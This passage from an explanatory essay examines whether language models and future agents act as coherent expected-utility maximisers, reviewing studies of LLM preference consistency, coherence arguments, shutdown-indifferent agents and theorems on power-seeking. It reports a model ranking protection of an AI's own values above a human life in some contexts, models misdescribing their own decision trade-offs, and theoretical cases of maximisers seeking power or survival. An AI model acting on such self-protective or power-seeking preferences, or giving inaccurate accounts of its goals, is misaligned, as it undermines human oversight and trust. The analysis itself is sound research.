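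With the two answers above, the set is worth 0.5 × ln(exp(2) + exp(0)) ≈ 1.06, slightly more than the better answer alone. The policy's expected reward is 0.88, and Pitis interprets the difference of about 0.18 as the value of being able to choose. An agent that is still learning may find that it has misjudged an action, and it can then change its choice, but it can't change a lottery that someone else runs. This is a sensible reason to value options while the agent is uncertain about them, but a much weaker one when it knows that one answer is worth 1 and the other 0. The formula assigns the same extra value in both cases.

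The proof relies heavily on the axiom that links an action's probability to the value of having it available, which Pitis acknowledges is a strong assumption. The axiom about ratios also has a well-known weakness. If the parts agent considers rail and road equally good, it picks each half the time. But if rail is listed twice under different names, the agent picks each of the three entries a third of the time, and so goes by rail two-thirds of the time. Pitis therefore recommends the axioms only where the actions are genuinely distinct, and treats the choice between a random policy and a strict maximiser as a design decision. As β gets smaller and the policy becomes less random, the agent's expected reward never falls and usually rises.

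## Do language models choose as if they had one utility function?

Common training methods don't aim to produce a strict expected-utility maximiser, so we have to measure whether a trained language model's preferences are coherent. Researchers do this by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether one utility function fits its answers. But a model can answer a questionnaire consistently and still choose differently when the same question comes up while it is writing a news article. It can also state one set of preferences and show another when it makes decisions. Researchers need separate evidence for each of these possibilities.

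### Fitting a utility function to inconsistent answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because it assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks among them at random. No fixed ranking fits such answers exactly. A random-utility model allows for this by treating an outcome's utility as a number that varies around an average each time the agent considers it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a version in which the variation follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

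P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

The denominator is the combined spread of the two utilities. Φ, the normal distribution function, gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number.

Suppose x's average utility is 0.5 higher than y's, y's is 0.5 higher than z's, and the combined spread of each pair is 1. Since Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, the model should choose x over y about 69% of the time, and y over z equally often. It should choose x over z about 84% of the time, because their averages differ by 1 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. The first two rates therefore predict the third. If the model chose z over x most of the time, no set of averages could fit all three rates. Researchers find the averages and spreads that make the observed answers most likely, then check the predictions on pairs they held back.

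Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures the strength of a preference by the gambles an agent would accept, whereas a random-utility model measures it by how reliably the agent chooses. The two scales need not agree. If a language model's choice frequencies put $100 at 1 and $0 at 0, those values don't determine the utility of an even chance of either. The language model follows expected-utility theory on this scale only if that gamble has a utility of 0.5.

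### Consistency in a single setting

Mazeika and colleagues described 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking Earth, and asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they preferred. The 18 open and 5 proprietary models, all released in 2024 or earlier, ranged from very small ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also reversed the order of the options. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

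Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three questions are cycles. An indecisive model can produce cycles even if it fits the formula perfectly. With the three outcomes above, random variation would produce one about 16% of the time. A rate below 1% therefore requires a model to be both decisive and almost entirely transitive.

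The researchers also asked models about lotteries. The difference between a lottery's fitted utility and the expected utility of its outcomes shrank as models grew, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances. These results support the claim that larger models come closer to maximising expected utility in this setting, but not that they do so exactly.

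Mazeika and colleagues found further evidence inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probe did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so this result alone does not show that the models use a utility when they choose.

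Later tests found less consistency. Tak and colleagues tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, according to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), although models complied substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes while working through a problem. Part of the disagreement with *Utility Engineering* may arise because a random-utility model treats an occasional preference reversal as noise, while a test of a strict axiom can count it as a violation.

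*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests whether language models' choices satisfy axioms of expected-utility theory. To test independence, the researchers mixed the same lottery into both options and recorded a violation if the model's choice reversed. But in the tests of independence and continuity, they instructed the model to act as a money-maximiser. Those results therefore measure how well it carries out an assigned objective, which may differ from how coherent its preferences are without instructions.

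### Choosing between investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied a narrower set of choices. They gave twelve models, all available in June 2026, menus of investments described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first.

Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token i a score u(i), called a logit. It then picks i with a probability proportional to exp(u(i)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choices are. Economists use the same formula for a person whose utilities vary randomly, and the Boltzmann-rational policy has the same form. Buchanan and Foster use this link, and in open models they could read the scores directly instead of estimating them from many answers. A model that scored answers by how early they come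 in the alphabet would also fit the formula, so fitting it doesn't make a model coherent. For that, the scores have to behave like utilities of investments when the researchers change the menu.

To estimate attitudes to risk, they assumed that an investment's utility is

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is now its expected return, σ its standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. One of their examples offers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The terms multiplied by β are 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125 and 0.04 + 0.0144 = 0.0544. The second investment is better if 0.12 − 0.05 is greater than β × (0.0544 − 0.0125), which means that β is below about 1.67. Every model they tested was averse to risk, but the degree varied with the company that made it, so two people who give identical instructions to different models may end up with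 different portfolios.

The models almost always ranked investments transitively and preferred investments with higher returns and lower risk. They also did well on continuity, but that test was easy to pass. It takes three investments that the model ranks A, B, C from best to worst, then gradually changes C into A, and the model compares the changed investment with B at each step. The model passes if it prefers B at some steps and the changed investment at others. A model that prefers A to B and B to C will nearly always pass, whether or not its preferences shift smoothly.

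Models did worst when something irrelevant changed. Moving an investment to a different place on the menu could change a model's score for it. Adding a third investment that was worse than both originals could change how strongly the model preferred one of them to the other. Buchanan and Foster found that these changes mostly affected the strength of a preference and reversed a choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. An earlier presentation of the project, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* (2026), warns that results about portfolios may not carry over to other kinds of choice.

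### Indifference, gaps and the order of the options

When the comparison is close, some models pick whichever option is labelled "A". *Sparks of Rationality* counts this as a failure of completeness. Buchanan and Foster count it as a failure of "reflexivity", which requires a model to treat the same investment alike under different labels. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as indifference, because a model with no preference must still pick something when it has to choose. As evidence, they report that averaging answers over both orders of the options, which turns "always A" into an even split, makes utilities much better at predicting held-out answers.

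We would also expect an even split from a preferential gap. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between 50 parts for the northern factory and 50 for the southern, and reliably prefers 51 parts to 50 for either factory. If it is indifferent between the two original options, it should choose 51 northern parts over 50 southern ones nearly every time, but if it has a preferential gap, its answers may still split evenly.

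A random-utility model of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used can't fit the second pattern. It can explain why the language model reliably prefers 51 parts to 50 for each factory only if all the spreads are small. But then one extra part should also settle the choice between factories.

None of these studies includes such a test in its measure of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues measure how decisively a model answers under different framings. *Sparks of Rationality* measures whether the model picks the same option when the order of the options is swapped, and Buchanan and Foster measure how much probability it gives to the permitted labels. A model could do well on all of these measures and still have preferential gaps.

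When questions take the same form, the evidence therefore suggests that larger models' answers mostly fit one ranking and that their inconsistencies are concentrated among close comparisons. It gives weaker support for the independence axiom, and it doesn't establish that models have complete preferences in the sense the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires.

### Must a next-word predictor have cyclic preferences?

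The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that making language models larger will not remove these inconsistencies. A language model predicts the next word, so when asked to choose an action, it selects the description most likely to come next, whereas a rational agent selects the action with the highest expected value. Goldstein argues that the probabilities of descriptions can't reliably take the form of expected values, so a next-word predictor must have intransitive preferences, which allow a trader to repeatedly take money from it.

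We can see how accurate prediction might lead to a cycle by imagining a model that has learned from three writers:

| Writer | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | Rail, road, sea |
| Second | Road, sea, rail |
| Third | Sea, rail, road |

As with the company board that votes by majority, two of the three writers prefer rail to road, two prefer road to sea, and two prefer sea to rail. If the model predicts what a randomly chosen writer would say, it gives each of these answers a probability of two-thirds, so its most likely answers form a cycle.

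However, if all the writers shared one ranking, an accurate predictor would give answers that fit it. Prediction alone therefore makes cycles possible but not unavoidable. They would be unavoidable if a good predictor must also be able to continue text by an inconsistent author, because some prompts would then always bring out a cycle. That premise is plausible, but it concerns every prompt that someone could write, so we can infer little from it about how often cycles occur in ordinary use. Buchanan and Foster also point out that a model can't have a cycle within one prompt, because it gives each answer a single score. Cycles can arise only when we compare its answers to different prompts.

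The argument applies less directly to models tuned by reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the untuned model's odds of choosing rail over sea by exp((r(rail) − r(sea))/β), where r is an answer's reward.

In the example, the untuned model prefers sea to rail by 2 to 1. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that training rewards rail most, road less and sea least. If rail earns 1 more than sea, the odds of rail over sea become exp(2)/2 ≈ 3.7, so the tuned model chooses rail over sea 79% of the time and the cycle disappears. If rail earns only 0.2 more, the odds are exp(0.4)/2 ≈ 0.75, so the model still prefers sea and the cycle remains. This calculation assumes that training finds the best policy and that the reward always ranks the routes the same way. Under those assumptions, reinforcement learning removes cycles between options with clearly different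 rewards but can leave them between options with similar rewards.

Tools weaken the argument further. An agent could run a program that looks up how many parts each route delivers and returns the route that delivers the most. The language model would then only have to copy the program's answer, and copying is an easy prediction. If the program applies one ranking, so will the agent. But the model still has to decide when to run the program and what to enter, and those choices could depend on how the task is worded.

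Goldstein's conclusion may still be correct about perfect rationality. As long as a model picks words at random, some sequence of its answers will be inconsistent, and even a cycle rate below 1% is not zero. *Revealed Rationality* also cites researchers who extracted value from language models in practice, using Dutch books and money pumps. But the tests of larger models give no sign that beginning as a next-word predictor forces a model to have highly cyclic preferences.

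### The same outcomes in a different task

A model with a single utility function over outcomes would rank them the same way whatever task it was performing. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions, changed the punctuation, wording and labels, and placed questions after long records of software engineering work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

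In these versions, though, the choice was unrelated to the surrounding text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead told models to make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with a neutral version that contained only the question. A model could reason for up to 768 tokens before it answered. The study covered Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

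One experiment used 50 outcomes concerning human lives, money, animals, world events, powers for AI systems and the model's own future. In each of the five contexts, the researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order, which gave 122,500 answers per model. They then fitted a separate utility function for each context.

The broad ranking hardly changed between contexts. The average rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means that two rankings are identical. But that figure depends heavily on easy comparisons, such as preferring a cure for Alzheimer's disease to a nuclear war. When the researchers tested outcomes individually, an average of 60.8% per model changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant changes in 33% of comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 12%.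 World events were the most stable category, while outcomes about animals and human lives changed rank more.

Some changes involved the outcomes that matter most for safety. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing a human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing the video blog and in none in the other three contexts.

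A second experiment asked models to compare 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Answers differed significantly between questions in 37% of 300 statistical tests. To see whether ordinary variation could explain this, the researchers retested Llama 3.3 70B, for which the figure was also 37%. Rewording the questions produced significant differences in 10% of tests, and changing the temperature in 5%. The sets of tests were not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the task itself affects the answers.

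### Exchange rates between outcomes

Small changes in utility can greatly change how much of one good a model would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated such exchange rates by fitting U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to the utility of each good, where N is the quantity. If two countries' curves have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b.

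For example, if a is 0.4 and d is 0.92, the exchange rate is exp(2.3), or about ten to one. If the combined spread is 1, the same difference means the model chooses one life in the favoured country over one life in the other about 82% of the time. A moderate tendency in single comparisons can therefore produce a large exchange rate, because the utility of additional lives rises slowly. GPT-4o's actual figures may differ from these, but any exchange rate calculated from such curves is sensitive to small errors in them.

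Trhlik and colleagues measured exchange rates differently, by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. Such ratios depend on the zero point, so the researchers gave "no change" a utility of 0 in every context. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing the extremes of five measurements exaggerates how much a ratio usually varies. Between two contexts, ratios differed by a factor of 1.55 on average. Ratios also become unstable when the second outcome's utility is close to 0, but they still varied between contexts when the researchers compared outcomes with large sums of money. For example, saving a life might have 1.5 times the utility of $1 million in one context and about 2.8 times in another.

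These differences don't prove that the models are irrational, because context dependence is a fault only when the context should make no difference, not when it carries information or changes the task. An instruction to write a Reddit post may change the task, because a model can reasonably try to choose what a typical Reddit user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects. A single utility function over combinations of outcome and task could also fit all the answers, but a researcher would have to measure the utilities in every task before using them to predict anything.

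For someone who wants to deploy a model, the size of the change matters more than its cause. A broad ranking from one questionnaire will probably hold in other kinds of writing, at least for outcomes as far apart as a cure and a war, but a precise trade-off probably won't. The neutral questionnaire also doesn't represent the average context well, because its rankings were the second most unusual of the five contexts, after the Reddit post.

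### Do models act on the preferences they state?

*Utility Engineering* relies mainly on stated preferences. The models say which outcome they prefer, but their answers have no consequences. As a partial check, Mazeika and colleagues asked questions that let a model reply freely, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is much better than chance when there are many paintings. However, the models were still only describing a choice, and up to 40% of the time they didn't name the option with the highest fitted utility.

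Medical decisions allow a stricter comparison, because a doctor's choice depends on both how likely an illness is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the probabilities that models report could explain their decisions. They gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In separate conversations, they asked each model how likely the illness was and whether it would diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

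The tests allow for any agent that maximises its expected utility minus a penalty that depends on its choice probabilities. This includes an agent following the optimal policy for KL-penalised training. The tests don't assume a particular utility function or that the model always picks the best action. They do require utility to depend only on the action and whether the patient is ill, because if it could depend on every detail of the case, any set of decisions would fit some utility function, as with the twitching robot.

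If such an agent really holds the belief it reports, its decision shouldn't help us predict whether the patient is ill once we know that belief. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 20 patients. Of these, 12 (60%) have it, compared with 18 (22.5%) of the other 80, so the model must have used information that its reported probability leaves out.

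All 16 combinations of model and illness failed this test. However, adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by only about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama. Rounding may explain some of the discrepancy, since a model that reports "30%" for anything from 25% to 35% also leaves out information.

A second test checks whether higher reported probabilities go with a shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill. The results clearly met this condition in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly violated it in one. Yamin and colleagues prove that some agent of this broad kind could hold the reported beliefs and make the observed decisions if and only if the results pass both tests. Since no combination passed the first test, none fits such an agent exactly. The decisions could still be coherent,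 because they might fit beliefs that the model didn't report.

With this caution about beliefs, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated how much weight the same models give to different mistakes. If an agent can't defer, it should diagnose an illness when the illness's probability is above

cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of missed illness)

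If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. If a model's stated ratio is nine to one but it rules out the illness in patients with a 15% chance of it, its decisions fit a ratio closer to three to one. The researchers found that models generally overstated the weight their decisions gave to a missed illness, as in this example.

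They then calculated how often each model's decisions matched those that its stated costs implied, and did the same for costs they had fitted to the decisions:

| Model | Match with stated costs | Match with fitted costs | Match with fitted costs when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
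| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to explain the same decisions. In some cases a model also deferred nearly every time, which a low cost for deferring easily explains. High scores in the middle column are therefore only modest evidence that a model is pursuing a coherent goal. Low scores in the first column are stronger evidence that a model's own account of its goal is unreliable, especially for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whose stated costs did worse than picking one of the three actions at random.

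The last column shows that decisions became more consistent when the prompt gave a probability, but the fitted costs also changed. The models deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly. Giving a model the correct probability had a similar effect on its costs, so Yamin and colleagues couldn't use corrected beliefs and the original costs to predict how much its decisions would improve.

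When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Even with these instructions, about a quarter of decisions didn't match the costs that best explained them.

These experiments still use written cases, and a model that runs tests, reads records and takes actions over several hours might behave differently. Trhlik and colleagues cite work that links the preferences models express in pairwise questions to the advice they give and the requests they refuse, so stated preferences may have some predictive value. But the medical results are a good reason for users to estimate a model's trade-offs from its decisions under the prompt they intend to use, instead of asking the model to describe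 them.

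## Will training or self-modification turn agents into expected-utility maximisers?

Today's language models only roughly fit a single utility function, but later agents might fit one much more closely. This could happen even if rationality doesn't require anyone to maximise expected utility. Agents might repair their own preferences, competition might remove agents that waste resources, or training might favour agents that steer reliably towards outcomes.

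### Agents that repair their own preferences

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. One is a drive to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function. In a talk, Self-Aware Systems' *agi 08 talk the basic ai drives* (2009), he imagines a chess program that also has to play checkers. To choose between the games, it must decide how much each one matters, and a utility function records that decision. Omohundro expects almost all such systems to protect their utility functions from later changes.

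Katja Grace makes a more cautious claim in the AI Impacts essay that discusses Shah's twitching robot. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that an agent whose actual preferences conflict still has a reason to change them. Suppose an assistant buys a user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. The user now pays $6 for less than the original membership offered. The assistant might want exactly these purchases, but if it wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to weigh them consistently.

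This pressure changes the agent's internal preferences, which in turn changes the preferences it displays. It applies only to conflicts that the agent can notice and correct. A commenter on Grace's essay points out that an agent might adopt a simple fix for one series of trades that leaves it worse off, without changing the rest of its preferences. Another commenter objects that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent's internal preferences to be coherent, and compares utility to a video-game character's health points, which are little help to a doctor trying to understand how a liver works.

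In the discussion, Grace and Shah largely agreed that coherence arguments could explain how an agent with weak goals comes to have stronger ones, but not why an intelligent system must have goals at all. They also agreed that the strength of this effect is unknown.

### Which way would an incoherent agent reform?

Grace also doubts that an incoherent agent must, by its own standards, want to become more coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It values one apple at $2, and $2 at two apples (at $1 each), so by its own preferences one apple is as good as two. Those preferences may lead it to give up apples for nothing, but they also imply that it has lost nothing of value. They could as easily give it a reason to become less coherent as more coherent.

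In practice, Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to keep preferences close to its original ones. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red ball is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding dolphins. The more coherent agent wastes less and so pursues its goals more effectively. Her evidence is mostly that people seem to become more coherent over time, which may not be true of AI systems.

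An agent with an objective separate from its preferences has a better reason to reform them. Each time the parts agent pays to trade rail for sea, sea for road, or road for rail, it makes a trade it prefers. But if it could have spent the fees on parts, they are a loss relative to its objective of delivering parts. Given that objective, the agent should rank first whichever route delivers the most parts. Without such an objective, the direction of reform depends on how the agent happens to detect and resolve conflicts.

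### Competition between agents

Competition can favour coherent agents even if no agent examines its own preferences. In a forum discussion of Shah's argument, one commenter imagines a pretend stock market for teenagers who don't care about making money but enjoy pushing prices to numbers such as 69 and 666. Nobody would take the many easy profits available. Another commenter replies that these students would soon run out of money and leave most of the trading to students with coherent strategies.

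The market would give more influence to students who keep their money, without changing what any student wanted. Inconsistency would hurt students only when it led them to make trades that cost them money. The shift in influence also depends on nobody refilling the losers' accounts. A company could keep paying the bills of an AI agent that wastes money if the agent were useful enough in other ways.

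Evolution is some evidence that selection can leave a lot of incoherence in place. Grace notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but adds that an agent that can change itself more easily might reform faster. The forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, which calls itself low-confidence speculation, argues that humans and other animals have many values whose influence depends on context. Fear, play and friendship helped animals survive and reproduce, but animals now seem to pursue them for their own sake. One reply is that many separate influences can still produce coherent behaviour, particularly if one of them is a habit of checking for waste.

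### Training on outcomes

In a more recent exchange about Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argues that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles. On this view, it doesn't matter that running in circles would maximise some strange utility function, because the training process doesn't use that function.

A commenter replies that this combines the claim that developers will train agents to care about outcomes with the claim that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will act like a coherent maximiser. Coherence arguments support only the second claim. The commenter thinks the first is reasonable, since developers already use automatic checks to reward models for results, but it is a prediction about developers and doesn't follow from any theorem. Another participant objects that "coherence arguments" is the best name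 available for a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's. The disagreement is partly about the name, but separating the two claims is useful because developers could decide to train agents differently.

Training of this kind selects policies that score well on the training tasks, so it affects displayed preferences. If the filing agent needs a minute for each colour swap and earns reward for each correctly filed document, training will discourage the swaps. If swaps take no time, cycling doesn't reduce its reward, and training may leave the cycle in place. An agent's objective can also differ from the reward, as it did for the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

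There is some evidence that training on results also improves consistency. *Revealed Rationality* cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast events. The model's probabilities became harder to exploit with combinations of bets, although the training did not directly reward consistency. This result is about beliefs, where accuracy requires coherence, and no comparable standard of accuracy requires an agent to rank every pair of outcomes.

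A designer can even use reward to encourage preferential gaps. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward function intended to give agents preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would have preferences about what it achieves before a given shutdown time, but no preference between being shut down earlier and later.

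### Would an agent sign a contract with itself?

Agents like this might not keep their preferential gaps. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has an incentive to fill them. They model the agent as a committee of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
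|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone occasionally offers to swap John and David's pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. As a committee, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

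They can do better by signing a contract in which each gives up one veto. Suppose they expect 20 chances to move from mushroom to anchovy and 60 to move from anchovy to pepperoni. If both always give up their vetoes, David gains 20 × 2 = 40 from the first kind of move but loses 60 × 1 = 60 from the second, so he won't sign. The contract can instead give David a one-in-three chance of losing his veto. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas then become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net effect is to replace 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, and each person gains 20.

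Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. By randomly adding preferences about C, the agent can get B more often and A less often, while getting C just as often. They conclude that only preferences without such gaps are stable, and that a utility function can represent those preferences. An agent could fill the gaps by committing itself in advance or by changing its own code.

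Thornley replies that this follows only if the agent accepts trades by the veto rule, one at a time, without looking ahead. An agent that foresees both trades can move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, as in the single-sweetening money pump, without completing its preferences. If the agent can't foresee the second trade, it won't know that it has missed a better pizza, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

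Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their committee looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. They suggest that this could describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences were set in advance by a designer, evolution or a training process. Thornley accepts that such a process might complete an agent's preferences, but notes that the argument is then no longer about what the agent itself would want.

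Even then, the designer needs to know which trades are likely. Suppose the agent must choose between parts for the north and parts for the south in one of two situations. In the first, choosing the south leads to an improved northern delivery. In the second, choosing the north leads to an improved southern delivery. The other choice in each situation leads to nothing further. If the situations are equally likely and the agent chooses the north with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is, so a fixed preference doesn't help. If the first situation has a probability of 60% and the second 40%, always choosing the south reduces the chance of a miss to 40%, but only foresight can eliminate it.

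Wentworth answers that a real agent may look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley extends the rule to this case by treating a trade as a lottery over what might follow it. The agent then avoids choosing a lottery when it prefers another available one, and it can still have preferential gaps between lotteries.

But Wentworth also points out that in Thornley's examples the agent doesn't prefer to keep the gaps in its preferences. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. If an agent has no preference between two deliveries, coming to prefer one won't make it choose between them in a way it now disprefers, so it may let someone fill the gap, or fill it by accident. A designer could train the agent to want to keep its current pattern of preferences, but Thornley wouldn't want to rely on this.

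### Coherence as a training penalty

Developers could also train for coherence directly. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes asking a model many artificial questions and penalising it in training according to how far its answers depart from a standard of rationality. Nobody has to label the right answers. The paper sets out three such penalties but does not report a training run.

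One penalty applies to probabilities and equals the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7, a bettor can stake 50 cents against each and make 15 cents whichever way the coin lands, so the penalty is 0.15. The penalty is zero exactly when the model's probabilities obey the laws of probability.

Another applies to choices under a budget. Suppose the parts agent has $10 to spend each week on parts for its two factories:

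| Week | Price of a northern part | Price of a southern part | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 northern, 4 southern |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 northern, 2 southern |

Each week, the agent could have bought the other week's parts for $8. If more parts are always better, no single utility function fits both choices. Shrinking the budgets used in these comparisons by 20%, to $8, removes the contradiction, because the rejected parts would then use up the whole budget. The penalty is therefore 0.2. This measure can miss a violation when two purchases cost exactly the same, so Andrews suggests drawing the prices at random. A third penalty tests whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can jointly explain a model's investments.

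Andrews stresses that coherence does not restrict which objective explains the behaviour. The filing agent that always chooses blue folders would incur no penalty. Suppose another agent chooses the right client's folder half the time and a blue one the other half. Training could make it consistent by teaching it always to choose the right client's folder or always to choose a blue one. If blue is easier to learn, the penalty could make the agent worse at its designer's task while improving its score. Andrews therefore recommends using such penalties alongside other training signals.

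The budget penalty could also remove preferential gaps that a designer wants. An agent that can't rank northern parts against southern ones might make both purchases above, because in neither week could it get more parts for one factory without getting fewer for the other. If the weeks belong to one task, the agent is penalised for real waste, since swapping the two purchases would have bought the same parts for $16 instead of $20. But the agent couldn't have saved money this way if the weeks are separate test questions.

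Andrews proposes testing a model's consistency only within a single role, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same answers in different roles. Within a role, it counts as a violation if rewording a question changes the model's answer. A model could therefore earn a perfect score in every role and still have a different utility function in each.

### Which conclusions about power need a maximiser?

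The prediction matters partly because it bears on the claim that advanced agents will seek power whatever their goals are. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines this claim for an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption and doubts that selection against wasteful agents justifies it.

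Power here means the range of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random maximiser is more likely than not to choose it. This conclusion can fail for other agents. The agent with Allais preferences, for example, paid a penny to lock its switch, which removed one of its own options. An agent with the same attitude to risk would have no reason to avoid extra options if it could stick to a plan.

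Tarsney proves a stronger result for cases where one position's range of available lotteries extends beyond another's in every direction. Whatever lottery an agent would choose in the weaker position, the stronger one lets it move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so an expected-utility maximiser will almost certainly choose the stronger position. A cautious agent that follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule and sticks to its plans would make the same choice, because her rule also counts any such shift as an improvement.

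The assumption that an agent maximises expected utility matters more when gaining power is risky. Suppose a maximiser values staying in a weaker position at 0.5, reaching a stronger one at 0.6, and a failed attempt at 0. It will try for the stronger position if the chance of failure is below one in six. An agent that ranks obedience lexicographically first would refuse if the attempt added even a tiny chance of disobeying.

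Tarsney's argument that agents will want to survive also assumes that a surviving agent can get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing. That may not hold for an agent like the one Thornley and colleagues want to train, which treats being shut down later as a different outcome from being shut down now and has no preference between them. If training gives the agent these preferences and it keeps them, it need not choose to survive.

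Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random maximisers will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. A second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each:

| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Raising one outcome |
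|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: utilities of 1, 1 and 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: utilities of 1, 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The position a random agent will probably choose depends on which kind of utility function is more common. This limit on prediction applies whether or not agents become maximisers. If no ranking can predict the choices of all maximisers, none can predict the choices of a wider group that includes them.

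An agent's choice is easier to predict when it has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser ranks this at least as high as any other position. So do many other agents, as long as they have a favourite outcome and don't mind how they bring it about. Tarsney notes that an agent might instead be averse to seeking power, and that these results may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world where gaining power requires sacrifices and many agents compete for it.

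## Should an agent maximise a utility function that may be wrong?

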